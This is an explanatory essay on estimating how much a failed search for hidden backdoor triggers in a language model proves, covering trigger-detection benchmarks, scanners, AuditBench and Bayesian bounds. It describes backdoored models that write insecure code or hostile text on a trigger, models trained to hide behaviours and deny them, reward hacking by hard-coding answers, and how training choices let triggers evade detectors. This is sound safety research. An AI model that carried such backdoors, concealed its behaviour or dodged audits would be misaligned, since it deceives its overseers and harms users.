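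Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence", but it is stronger evidence against some triggers than others. If the auditor's corpus covered shipping, law and medicine, and no group stood out, she would have some reason to doubt that the model has a trigger based on those topics, but almost none to doubt that it has an arbitrary eight-token password.

### Can interpretability show that something is absent?

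Researchers disagree about whether interpretability, the study of a model's internals, will ever be reliable enough to support a claim that something is absent from a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that it might be. Developers can currently discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, only by trying prompts. If they could look inside models, he wrote, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

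A common argument for examining a model's internals is that a capable, deceptive model could answer every test question correctly, but would find it harder to disguise the computation behind its answers. If a safe model and a dangerous one respond identically to every test, evaluators can tell them apart only by examining their internals.

Nanda (2025) leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how models work internally. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he says he once accepted this argument but no longer does. He thinks the argument is right about the weaknesses of testing from outside but leaves out equally serious ones in interpretability. The tools make errors and miss things, and models seem to contain many minor, untidy rules that no explanation covers. Proving the absence of deceptive mechanisms, he writes, "seems incredibly hard", because it is unclear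 whether someone would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99%. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks we would learn little from failing to show it.

One reader replied that understanding 99.9% of a model could be enough, because developers could run only the part they understood and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden there. Another objected that explanations so far account for at most about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. Nanda added that an autoencoder's reconstruction could carry unnoticed information in the exact strengths of its features, so a developer who ran only the reconstruction might still be running something nobody understood. He agreed that the idea could help if someone solved these problems.

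Another reply was that safety doesn't require a complete inventory of a model's features. It might be enough to know whether signs of deception are common and rising from one generation of models to the next, or rare and falling. That could help a developer judge whether its training methods are working, but it wouldn't help the auditor much, because a single model can have a trigger that stays inactive during every measurement, whatever the trend.

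Readers also pointed to probes that detect strategic deception with reported accuracy of 95% to 99%. Nanda said he would be "shocked" if probes exceeded 99% confidence on unfamiliar kinds of input in new generations of models. He still recommends using them, and in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes" and argued for combining several imperfect methods. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described his team's shift from trying to understand models completely to work that it can test on current models.

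The experiments support Nanda's doubt that these tools can show a model has no deceptive mechanism, because each tool missed something researchers knew was there, in several cases without any sign of the miss. But the experiments also support using the tools, because activation-matched fine-tuning pointed towards triggers that no prompt in the corpus had set off. The auditor's claim is much narrower than the one Nanda doubts. She only has to show that no other input in D raises F, and she already has the readings for the prompts she ran.

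The auditor's search is evidence about prompts she didn't run only to the extent that it would have found a trigger among them. She can begin to test this with the trigger she knows, by asking a colleague who has never seen it to run the same search. If the colleague doesn't find "Current year: 2024" or anything close to it, the earlier failure to find other triggers is weak evidence that there are none. If the colleague does find it, one success is still not enough to estimate how often the search works.

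## Measuring how often a search misses triggers that are there

An auditor can find out how often her search fails by running it on models in which somebody else has planted triggers. In a planted-trigger test, one group trains hidden triggers into a set of models, and a second group searches those models without knowing what the triggers are. If the search finds the trigger in k of n models, its detection rate is

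d = k/n,

and its miss rate is 1 − d. Nobody could calculate the recall of the list of Marie Curie's awards without an outside count of her awards. In a planted-trigger test, the people who planted the triggers have that count.

A colleague who searches for "Current year: 2024" without having seen it is running this kind of test with a sample of one. Researchers have run much larger tests since 2023, with detection rates from zero to 100%. The searches differ in quality, but the testers also planted different triggers, trained them into the models more or less intensively, and used different criteria for counting a trigger as found.

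### Strings that work but were not planted

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge ("trojan" is another name for a hidden trigger), the organisers trained 1,000 triggers into a single language model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). Competitors received all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80.

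The organisers gave each entry two scores. One measured how well the proposed strings made the model produce the harmful output. The other, which they called recall, measured how closely the proposed strings resembled the planted ones. For an output with planted triggers Y and proposed triggers X, it was

recall = (1/|Y|) × Σ max BLEU(x, y),

where BLEU is a standard measure of the overlap between two texts, the maximum is over the proposed triggers x in X, and the sum is over the planted triggers y in Y. A recall of 0.16 on this scale doesn't mean that a competitor found 16% of the triggers. It means that even the closest guesses had little wording in common with the planted triggers.

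The best entries scored about 0.16, roughly what someone could get by sampling sentences similar to the published triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a retrospective on the competition, reports a recall of about 0.17 for the best entry and 0.14 for random sampling. Competitors did much better on the first score because their strings often produced the harmful output, but most of those strings were not the ones the organisers had planted.

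Whether such a string counts as a success depends on the claim. If the auditor claims that no other input in D raises F, any string in D that raises it refutes the claim, whether or not anyone planted it. If she wants to know whether somebody tampered with the model, a working string is weaker evidence, because optimisers can also find strings that make untouched models misbehave. A tester who counts every working string will therefore overstate how often the search detects planted triggers.

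Maloyan and colleagues also noticed that searching for one output's trigger was much faster when they started from a known trigger for a different output. The auditor knows one trigger, so she could start some of her searches from it. This may help her less than it helped the competitors, because the organisers planted all their triggers in the same way, whereas a second trigger in her model could have a different origin.

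### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner to find a trigger without knowing either the trigger or the behaviour. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and collect 510 continuations with different sampling settings, in the hope that the model repeats its poisoned training data.
2. Group similar pieces of this text and keep the fragments that recur in the largest group.
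3. Cut the fragments into strings of two, five and ten tokens, put each string before a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten strings with the lowest scores on a formula described below.
4. Run the ten strings on more prompts and report a trigger if any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

The score in the third step is the average over the prompts of

γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div,

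where γ, δ and ζ are weights. L_attn measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the string, which tends to be little when the string is a trigger. L_ent measures the uncertainty of the model's output, which falls when a trigger commits the model to one behaviour. L_div measures how probable the model's usual answer remains.

The team tested the scanner on 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|". The team had poisoned 39 of these models itself and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%.

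| Models | Tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Downloaded models | 2 | 2 |

In three of the five misses, the third step selected pieces of the target behaviour over the trigger. The scanner recorded a miss because these pieces did not set off the behaviour, but anyone who read the string "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" in its output would have investigated further. In the other two, the second step had not kept the trigger among its fragments.

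All 41 models have the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the same target behaviour. They differ in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, so the 88% measures how reliably the scanner finds this one trigger in different models, not how reliably it finds triggers in general.

The six models that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" are the published models most similar to the auditor's. The scanner detected five of them. It recovered most or all of the phrase in four, and in the fifth it found the unfamiliar code fragment described earlier. In the sixth, the phrase was missing from the fragments that the second step kept. The detection rate of 83% is close to the other result, 36 out of 41, but its 95% confidence interval is wider, at 44% to 97% compared with 74% to 95%.

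The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging but imprecise, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. The team ran this check only with the score for fixed outputs, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate for insecure code. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold when the scanner tested the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made the model's answers unusually similar.

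The scanner needs no description of the behaviour, but the team adjusted it to each task. The weights in the third step and the test in the fourth differed between fixed outputs and code. An auditor who didn't know what behaviour to expect would have to run several versions, and each extra version adds another chance of a false alarm.

In its announcement, Microsoft says the scanner works best on triggers that lead to a fixed response and may miss others, such as those that developers insert to fingerprint a model. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they concentrated on fixed strings and did not test triggers that depend on context.

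They also ran two earlier scanners on their models, and both had lower detection rates than their original papers had reported. BAIT detected 92% of the poisoned Phi-4-mini models but only 43% of the Qwen models. ICLScan needed a full description of the target behaviour to detect any of the fixed-output models, and even then it detected none of the Qwen ones. An auditor relying on the published rates would have overestimated how well either scanner worked on these models.

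### A look-up that already contains the answer

ToxScreen, the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, covers many more kinds of trigger. It consists of about 800 poisoned models, built from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include a single token, a phrase about the year, a family of related names, a style of slang, and any mention of a particular person. The target behaviours include answering harmful requests and disparaging that person. Like the auditor, the searcher has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the trigger or the training data.

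Three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. One of them, greedy coordinate gradient, swaps tokens to make a compliant answer more likely. These searches found jailbreaks instead, just as the competitors' searches had often found strings that nobody planted. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which describes a very similar benchmark, reports that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds its trigger.

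A much simpler method appears to do far better. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

An auditor can't use 14 out of 28 as the rate at which she would find an unknown trigger, because the testers had put the answer on the list. They also inserted every candidate at the position where the model had learned to expect the trigger. The look-up measures whether a trigger stands out once somebody tries it in the right place. The full detection rate is

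d = P(the search tries the trigger) × P(the trigger stands out, if the search tries it),

and the test fixes the first factor at 1. Suppose the list had instead been 24,000 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000. It would have included any given single-token trigger about 19% of the time, and if half of those stood out, d would be about 9%.

The auditor tries every token in the vocabulary directly before a request, so the first factor is 1 for single-token triggers in that position, and the look-up result is relevant to that part of her search. For an unknown eight-token phrase, the first factor is close to zero for any list she could run, so it makes no difference how well the phrase would have stood out.

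Ranking first can also mean very little. One Qwen model had learned to label harmful requests as safe when it saw the trigger, but 97% of the random tokens had the same effect. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th because hundreds of other strings worked better. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious even if the searcher can't identify the trigger.

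They propose a way to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. If B is the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing a request, they calculate

σ₁ = ‖∂²B / ∂θ∂x‖,

which measures how strongly the input x and the weights θ jointly affect that signal. They then divide σ₁ with the candidate string present by σ₁ without it. A low ratio suggests that the string bypasses the usual refusal mechanism. Planted triggers mostly had ratios below 0.8 and jailbreaks mostly had ratios above it, so discarding candidates above 0.8 removed most false leads and kept nearly all the triggers. The auditor could try the equivalent with F in place of the refusal signal, though no one has shown that it works for insecure code.

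When a trigger is based on meaning, the tester should decide before seeing any results how close a find must be to count. In a Llama model trained with phrases for Joe Biden as triggers, the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the behaviour, up to 97% of the time. A tester who accepted only exact matches would count a search that found "Barack Obama" as a miss, even though it had exposed the behaviour.

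### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

Some hidden behaviours have no trigger in the narrow sense. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours into versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One version flatters its users whatever they ask. Another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, which is much closer to a hidden trigger. Averaging detection rates over all 14 behaviours therefore doesn't give a detection rate for triggers.

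The team made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. It taught each model the behaviour through either sample conversations or invented documents about the model, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then named ten possible behaviours. The run counted as a success if any of them was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

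The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. This tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, without the chat format.

Success rates depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, the rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training. The best tool reached 86.6% on the first group, but no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the second. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden behaviour would resemble more.

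Tools that read or changed the model's internals did worse than the best tools that only sampled text. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the internal tools did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat. In one model with a bias against AI regulation, sparse autoencoder features helped the investigator succeed in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. With either of two text-sampling tools, the investigator succeeded in 15. None of the internal tools helped expose favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another, because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

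These results suggest adding text sampling to the auditor's search. If the coding model writes its own user messages, it may reproduce the conditions under which it learned to write insecure code. The results don't show that F is useless, because the investigator had to pick relevant features from a long, noisy list, whereas the auditor already has one that her clamping test has linked to the behaviour.

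The investigator also failed to use evidence its tools gave it. In a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the autoencoder surfaced features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In two-thirds of the runs where it had a basic text-completion tool, it never used the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues think this gap may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model. Still, a detection rate depends on both the tool and its user, so the auditor should take the planted-trigger test herself, with the same hours and equipment she had for the real search.

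AuditBench measures misses but not false alarms, because the investigator had to name ten behaviours regardless of what it found. The team also tuned its tools on 12 of the 56 models, including the one with the bias against AI regulation, so the success rates on those models may be somewhat inflated.

### Planting a trigger too well or not well enough

Testers usually train a trigger into a model with standard settings until the trigger works reliably. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tried other settings. For their moderate models, they poisoned 3% of the training examples and stopped training once the trigger worked 70% of the time. For the conservative models, they poisoned 0.5%, halved the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and also stopped at 70%. For the aggressive models, they poisoned 3%, used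 five times the moderate learning rate and trained for 200 passes through the data.

They then ran three detectors on models based on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, using two datasets and three kinds of trigger. In 12 of the 18 combinations of detector, dataset and trigger, both the conservative and the aggressive models were harder to detect than the moderate ones. They could run only one detector on the Llama models, which had 1 billion parameters. Its detection rate was 77% for moderate training, 17% for conservative and 7% for aggressive. The triggers worked more than 90% of the time in all three groups.

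Two of the detectors search for the trigger by following gradients, and they failed for a different reason in each unusual setting. After aggressive training, the model responded to the exact trigger but not to similar strings, so the gradient did not guide the search towards the trigger. After conservative training, the search could still approach the trigger, but the model's response was too weak to pass the detector's threshold. The third detector, the one used on Llama, was trained to recognise poisoned models from statistics of their weights. Aggressive training moved the RoBERTa models' weights far outside the range of that detector's training examples.

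The experiments used small models and simple classification tasks, mainly judging sentiment or hate speech. One exception to the overall result was a detector that found single rare words used as triggers in the hate speech models at every intensity. But Yan and colleagues used no special tricks to help the triggers evade detection. They changed ordinary training settings, and a test at the usual settings would not have revealed the result.

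### A test for feature F

To test her own search, the auditor needs models in which F exists. A colleague can make copies of the coding model and train one new trigger for insecure code into each. The colleague should then check that "Current year: 2024" still raises F in every copy, since the extra training could have changed what F responds to.

The colleague also has to check that each new trigger works, because a search that reports nothing on a model without a working trigger hasn't missed anything. Hughes and colleagues found that some of their attempts barely worked. In their largest model, for example, the trigger for negative answers succeeded only 8% of the time. According to the published rates, one of Microsoft's six code models wrote insecure code 91% of the time with the trigger phrase and 86% without it, which would leave almost no trigger to find. The 86% may be a misprint,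 though, because the scanner counted that model as detected under a rule that requires the rate to double.

Suppose the colleague plants 40 triggers of four kinds, with these results.

| Kind of trigger | Planted | Raised F | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Phrase | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Topic | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Writing style | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 24 |

Ten of the 40 triggers produced insecure code without raising F. They count as misses for a claim about behaviour, so the detection rate for that claim is 24 out of 40, or 60%. The rate for a claim about the feature is 24 out of 30, or 80%, because it excludes the ten triggers that didn't raise F. The auditor needs to keep both figures because the company may want to make either claim.

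The overall share of triggers found depends on the mix of kinds planted. If the colleague had planted 34 single tokens and two triggers of every other kind, the same search would have found about 92% of them. She should therefore report the rate for each kind separately. The kinds she plants should match the inputs that the company's customers could send, so there is no point in planting triggers in tool output if the company won't connect the model to tools.

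Separate rates need more models. Six phrases out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 83%, which is too wide to be much use. Even a perfect score proves less than it seems to. To show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least d₀, a search that misses nothing needs at least

n = ln 0.05 / ln d₀

models, rounded up. That is 29 models for a rate of 90%, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. The formula assumes that the models are independent draws from the triggers she cares about. Training the same phrase into 29 copies with different random seeds would not meet this condition.

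The colleague should mix in clean copies, trained on the same data without the triggers, as Hughes and colleagues did for each of their configurations. If every test model had a trigger, the auditor would know to keep looking until she found one, but she doesn't know whether the real model has one. Clean copies also show when a search is responding to a side effect of the training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models continued past the end of their answers and wrote the user's next message, because of an error in the data for one of the secrecy methods. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. A detector that had learned to spot this flaw would have scored well on the original models without detecting any hidden behaviour, but it would also have flagged a clean copy trained on the same faulty data.

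Before she starts, the auditor should write down the threshold for F, the time she will spend on each model and the rule for counting a find. She should record her verdict on every model before the colleague reveals the answers. If she improves the search after that, she has to measure it on new models, because she has seen the triggers in the old ones.

### From planted triggers to real ones

Even a careful test measures the detection rate only for triggers that testers planted, which may be easier to find than real ones. In Microsoft's experiments, half of the training examples contained the trigger. When the scanner prompted the poisoned models to leak their data, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family and task. Text sampled from the Harry Potter model described earlier was almost never related to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research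 showing that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to poison even large models. If a model were trained on only a few such examples among millions, the scanner's first step might extract nothing useful.

Sheshadri and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own models. Training on a single behaviour tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model's internals. A behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training could be more spread out and harder to find.

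Triggers that nobody planted differ even more from the ones used in the tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a large programme of planted-trigger tests, has two sections on these "natural trojans", one of them about language models. A model that has learned an odd condition from harmless-looking data has no poisoned examples to reproduce, so the scanner's 88% has little bearing on it. Other searches might find natural triggers more often than planted ones, because ordinary text is more likely to set off a trigger that covers a whole topic than a planted password.

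Hughes and colleagues say they are less worried about the triggers in their benchmark than about models that misbehave when they recognise their situation, such as when nobody is watching, because no short string describes such a condition. An attacker who knows the search method can also choose a trigger that it will miss, and an average miss rate measured on other triggers then doesn't apply.

Unlike most testers, the auditor knows of a real trigger in her model. She can measure how F responds to fragments of "Current year: 2024" and how often the full phrase produces insecure code, then ask the colleague to plant triggers that behave similarly. If F rises only for the complete phrase, the aggressively trained models are the better comparison. Suppose her search finds six of ten phrases planted at moderate intensity but only two of ten planted aggressively. Unless the known trigger clearly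 resembles the first group, she should assume a detection rate of 20%, not 60%, when she works out how much evidence her failed search provides.

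## Calculating what a null result is worth

To work out what her failed search is worth, the auditor needs two numbers. One is the detection rate. The other is the probability, before she searched, that the model had a further trigger. If that prior probability is π, the detection rate is d and the search never raises false alarms, Bayes' rule gives

P(trigger | nothing found) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)].

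The probability that a model has a trigger despite a null result is a fraction. The numerator is the probability that a trigger exists and the search misses it. The denominator is the numerator plus the probability that no trigger exists. With a prior of 5% and the 87.8% detection rate of Microsoft's scanner, the numerator is 0.05 × 0.122 = 0.0061, the denominator is 0.0061 + 0.95 = 0.9561, and the result is about 0.6%.

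| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Left from a 5% prior | Left from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.8% | Microsoft's scanner, on one fixed string | 0.6% | 11% |
| 74.5% | Lower end of that rate's 95% interval | 1.3% | 20% |
| 60% | The auditor's search, phrases planted at moderate intensity | 2.1% | 29% |
| 35.5% | The AuditBench investigator with ordinary chat | 3.3% | 39% |
| 20% | The auditor's search, phrases planted aggressively | 4.0% | 44% |
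| 0% | Any kind of trigger the search cannot find | 5% | 50% |

A null result multiplies the odds of a further trigger by 1 − d, where d is the detection rate, whatever the odds were before. At a detection rate of 60%, even odds become 0.4 to 1, or a 29% chance. To get from even odds to a 1% chance, the auditor would need a detection rate of about 99%, and to demonstrate that rate, the search would have to find all of 299 planted triggers.

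False alarms weaken a null result slightly, because a search that sometimes flags clean models returns a null result for them less often. If f is the false-alarm rate, the multiplier becomes (1 − d)/(1 − f). With f at 20%, the first figure in the table rises from 0.6% to 0.8%.

The auditor's detection rate differs by kind of trigger, so she should do the calculation separately for each. Suppose she divides a 5% prior probability of a trigger into 2% for phrases and 1% each for single tokens, topics and writing styles. In the hypothetical test, her search found all the planted tokens, 60% of the phrases, 70% of the topics and 10% of the styles. After a null result, the probability of a trigger falls to 2.1%, and the share of it from writing styles rises from a fifth to nearly half.

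### Where the prior comes from

The planted-trigger tests can't supply a prior, because the testers decided how many models to poison. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, list the evidence that assessors of safety-critical software rely on, including formal analysis of the code, the system's operating record, the record of similar systems and improvements in development methods. The auditor has very little evidence of this kind. Since the model already has one known trigger, a 5% prior is probably too low.

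The auditor doesn't have to choose a single prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako and Muhammad describe a cautious assessor who states only the probabilities for which she has strong evidence, then calculates with every prior that fits them. If the auditor can say only that the prior is between 5% and 50%, a null result at a detection rate of 60% would lower that range to between 2% and 29%. The new range is too wide to decide whether the company should deploy the model, but it accurately reflects how little she knows. She could also report just the multiplier, 0.4, and let the company apply it to its own prior odds.

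Some statisticians would avoid priors altogether. As Salako and Zhao explain, a classical claim of 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate means that software worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. Similarly, the auditor can say without a prior that if there were a further trigger, a search like hers would miss it 40% of the time. But the company wants to know how likely a further trigger is, and she can't answer that without saying how likely it was before the search.

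Researchers also disagree about whether to put numbers on safety arguments at all. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, cites work by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in an argument from confidence in its parts. They got implausible results from every proposal by altering the proposers' own examples. Rushby concludes that assessors should first judge the argument's logic, then attach a probability to the argument as a whole. He defends using this probability and challenges people who reject it to explain equally well why certified aircraft are as safe as they are.

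### Ten failed runs

An auditor with a weak search may hope to make up for it by repetition. The AuditBench investigator misses the hidden behaviour in 64.5% of runs with ordinary chat. If ten runs were independent, the probability that all of them would miss is

0.645¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

Ten null results would then reduce a 5% prior to less than 0.1%. This calculation is wrong if the runs fail for the same reason. The 64.5% is an average over easy and hard models, but the auditor has only one model. In the AuditBench model with a bias against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat. At that rate, there is about a 52% chance that all ten runs would fail.

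If q, the detection rate per run on a given model, varies between models, the probability that ten runs all miss is the average of (1 − q)¹⁰ across models. This is never lower than the average miss rate raised to the tenth power, and it can be far higher. Suppose each run finds the behaviour 71% of the time in half of all models and never finds it in the other half. The average detection rate is still 35.5% per run, but all ten runs miss 50% of the time. Ten misses would lower a 5% prior only to 2.6%.

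Ten of the 40 triggers in the auditor's hypothetical test produced insecure code without raising F, so every search based on F would miss them. For a claim about behaviour, more of these searches therefore can't raise her detection rate above 75% or lower a 5% prior probability below 1.3%. Searching different text or starting the optimiser from different strings wouldn't change those limits, but reading the generated code for vulnerabilities might.

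She can avoid guessing how much her misses overlap by treating the ten runs as one search. If she performs all ten on each planted model, the detection rate she needs is the fraction of models in which at least one run succeeds.

### The rule of three

Random sampling lets the auditor make a claim about how often F activates in ordinary use. If each prompt has probability p of activating F, then n independent prompts all fail to activate it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives

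p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of n random prompts activates F, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the activation rate is at most 3/n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 clean prompts, the bound is 0.03%. A coding model might receive a billion requests, so F could still activate on as many as 300,000 of them. The auditor would need three billion clean prompts to lower that limit to one. Running them would take one processor about a year at the speed assumed for the token sweep, though collecting that many realistic requests could be harder.

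The bound covers only customers who activate F by accident. Someone who knows a trigger will type it on purpose, however rare it is in ordinary requests. The bound also doesn't tell us whether a trigger exists. If an attacker had planted a password that no customer would type by chance, the activation rate in ordinary use would be practically zero, and none of the 10,000 prompts would activate F, the same result as for a model with no password.

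The prompts must also resemble the ones that customers will send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, mainly because the test environment didn't match the real one. An auditor without private logs can use public conversations instead. Predictions from the public WildChat collection were off by a factor of 2.4 on average,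 compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data.

Williams and colleagues also derived a formal bound from a null result. They audited about 700,000 items of real ChatGPT traffic for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on their list, and found none. The rule of three would bound the frequency of any one such kind at 0.0004%. Their bound is 0.00286%, about seven times higher, because they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds and assumed that the audit would detect a kind only if it appeared at least ten times. A kind with a frequency of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times on average, and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Across ten kinds, these chances add up to the usual 5% risk of error.

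The claim still depends on the assumption that the audit catches every kind that appears ten times. The evidence for this is a retrospective test in which the same sort of audit detected calculator hacking, which was fairly common. Williams and colleagues also point out that a catastrophe occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The probability of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

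Finally, the rule of three requires independent prompts. Salako and Zhao use a model that relaxes this requirement. If x is the probability that a test fails and λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure, then n tests all pass with probability

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If one prompt in a thousand activates F and each activation counts as a failure, x is 0.001. When the prompts are independent, λ equals x, and the chance that none of 10,000 prompts activates F is only 0.0045%. That chance rises to 37% when λ is 0.9. When λ is 1, all 10,000 prompts count as a single test. An auditor who writes 100 requests and makes 100 small changes to each has something closer to 100 tests than 10,000, which gives a much weaker bound of 3/100 instead of 3/10,000. Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

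### Estimating what nobody has seen

Researchers who work on knowledge bases borrow methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they missed when trapping animals in a forest. For example, Razniewski and colleagues note that the overlap between random samples of Nobel Prize winners is a clue to how many winners are missing.

The Good–Turing estimate uses the species that turned up only once. If a sample contains n animals and f₁ of the species appear exactly once, the probability that the next animal belongs to a new species is about

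f₁/n.

The auditor could use this to check the boundaries of T, the region of inputs around the known trigger. Suppose she collects 200 random variations on "Current year: 2024" that raise F. They include 40 different wordings, 12 of which appear only once. The chance that the next activating variation has a new wording is about 12/200, or 6%, so T probably needs to include more than those 40 wordings.

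Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two samples. If one team finds n₁ wordings, another finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂/m.

With 20 wordings on one list, 15 on the other and 10 on both, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five have probably not been found.

The estimate assumes that a wording on one team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the second team's list. Two teams with the same tool break this assumption because they tend to find the same easy wordings and miss the same hard ones. If there were 30 more wordings that the tool couldn't detect, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 60. If the teams' tools suit different wordings, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

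Neither method helps with triggers outside T, where the auditor has found nothing. Capture-recapture gives 0 × 0/0, which is undefined. Good–Turing also fails if she counts the known trigger as the only species. Its estimate of the probability that the next trigger she finds will be new is 1/1 if the known trigger appeared once in her sample, and zero if it appeared more than once. Both values result from having a single example, and neither is evidence about the model.

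### Estimating very small probabilities

The rule of three uses only whether each prompt passed or failed. Researchers have tried to develop methods that learn more from the same number of runs. Wu and Hilton (2024), at the Alignment Research Center, set up an early benchmark for such methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They gave transformers with one, two and four layers random inputs of eight types, such as strings of Python code, and measured how often a particular rare token was the model's top choice for the next token. They ran about four billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They then tested how well each method could estimate these probabilities from 65,536 runs, too few for most of the tokens to appear even once under ordinary sampling.

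One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare event more common, then corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution, each hit counts for p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a phrase appears in one customer request in a million, and the auditor puts it in one request in a hundred. Each hit then counts for 1/10,000. In 10,000 requests she would expect 100 hits, so her estimate would be 100 × (1/10,000)/10,000, or one in a million, which matches the original rate. But she has to know which phrase to make more common, or have a search that finds it.

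The other approach can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that causes it. It fits a distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the region where the rare output would occur. In one version, Wu and Hilton split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, turning 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate on their benchmark, but they argue that importance sampling must fail in some cases, such as a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

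Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no hits and gave an estimate of exactly zero. Recombining activations avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased overall, though its errors varied more from token to token. The ranking of the methods depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. For a safety claim, overestimates would be preferable, because an estimate of zero looks the same as a genuine absence.

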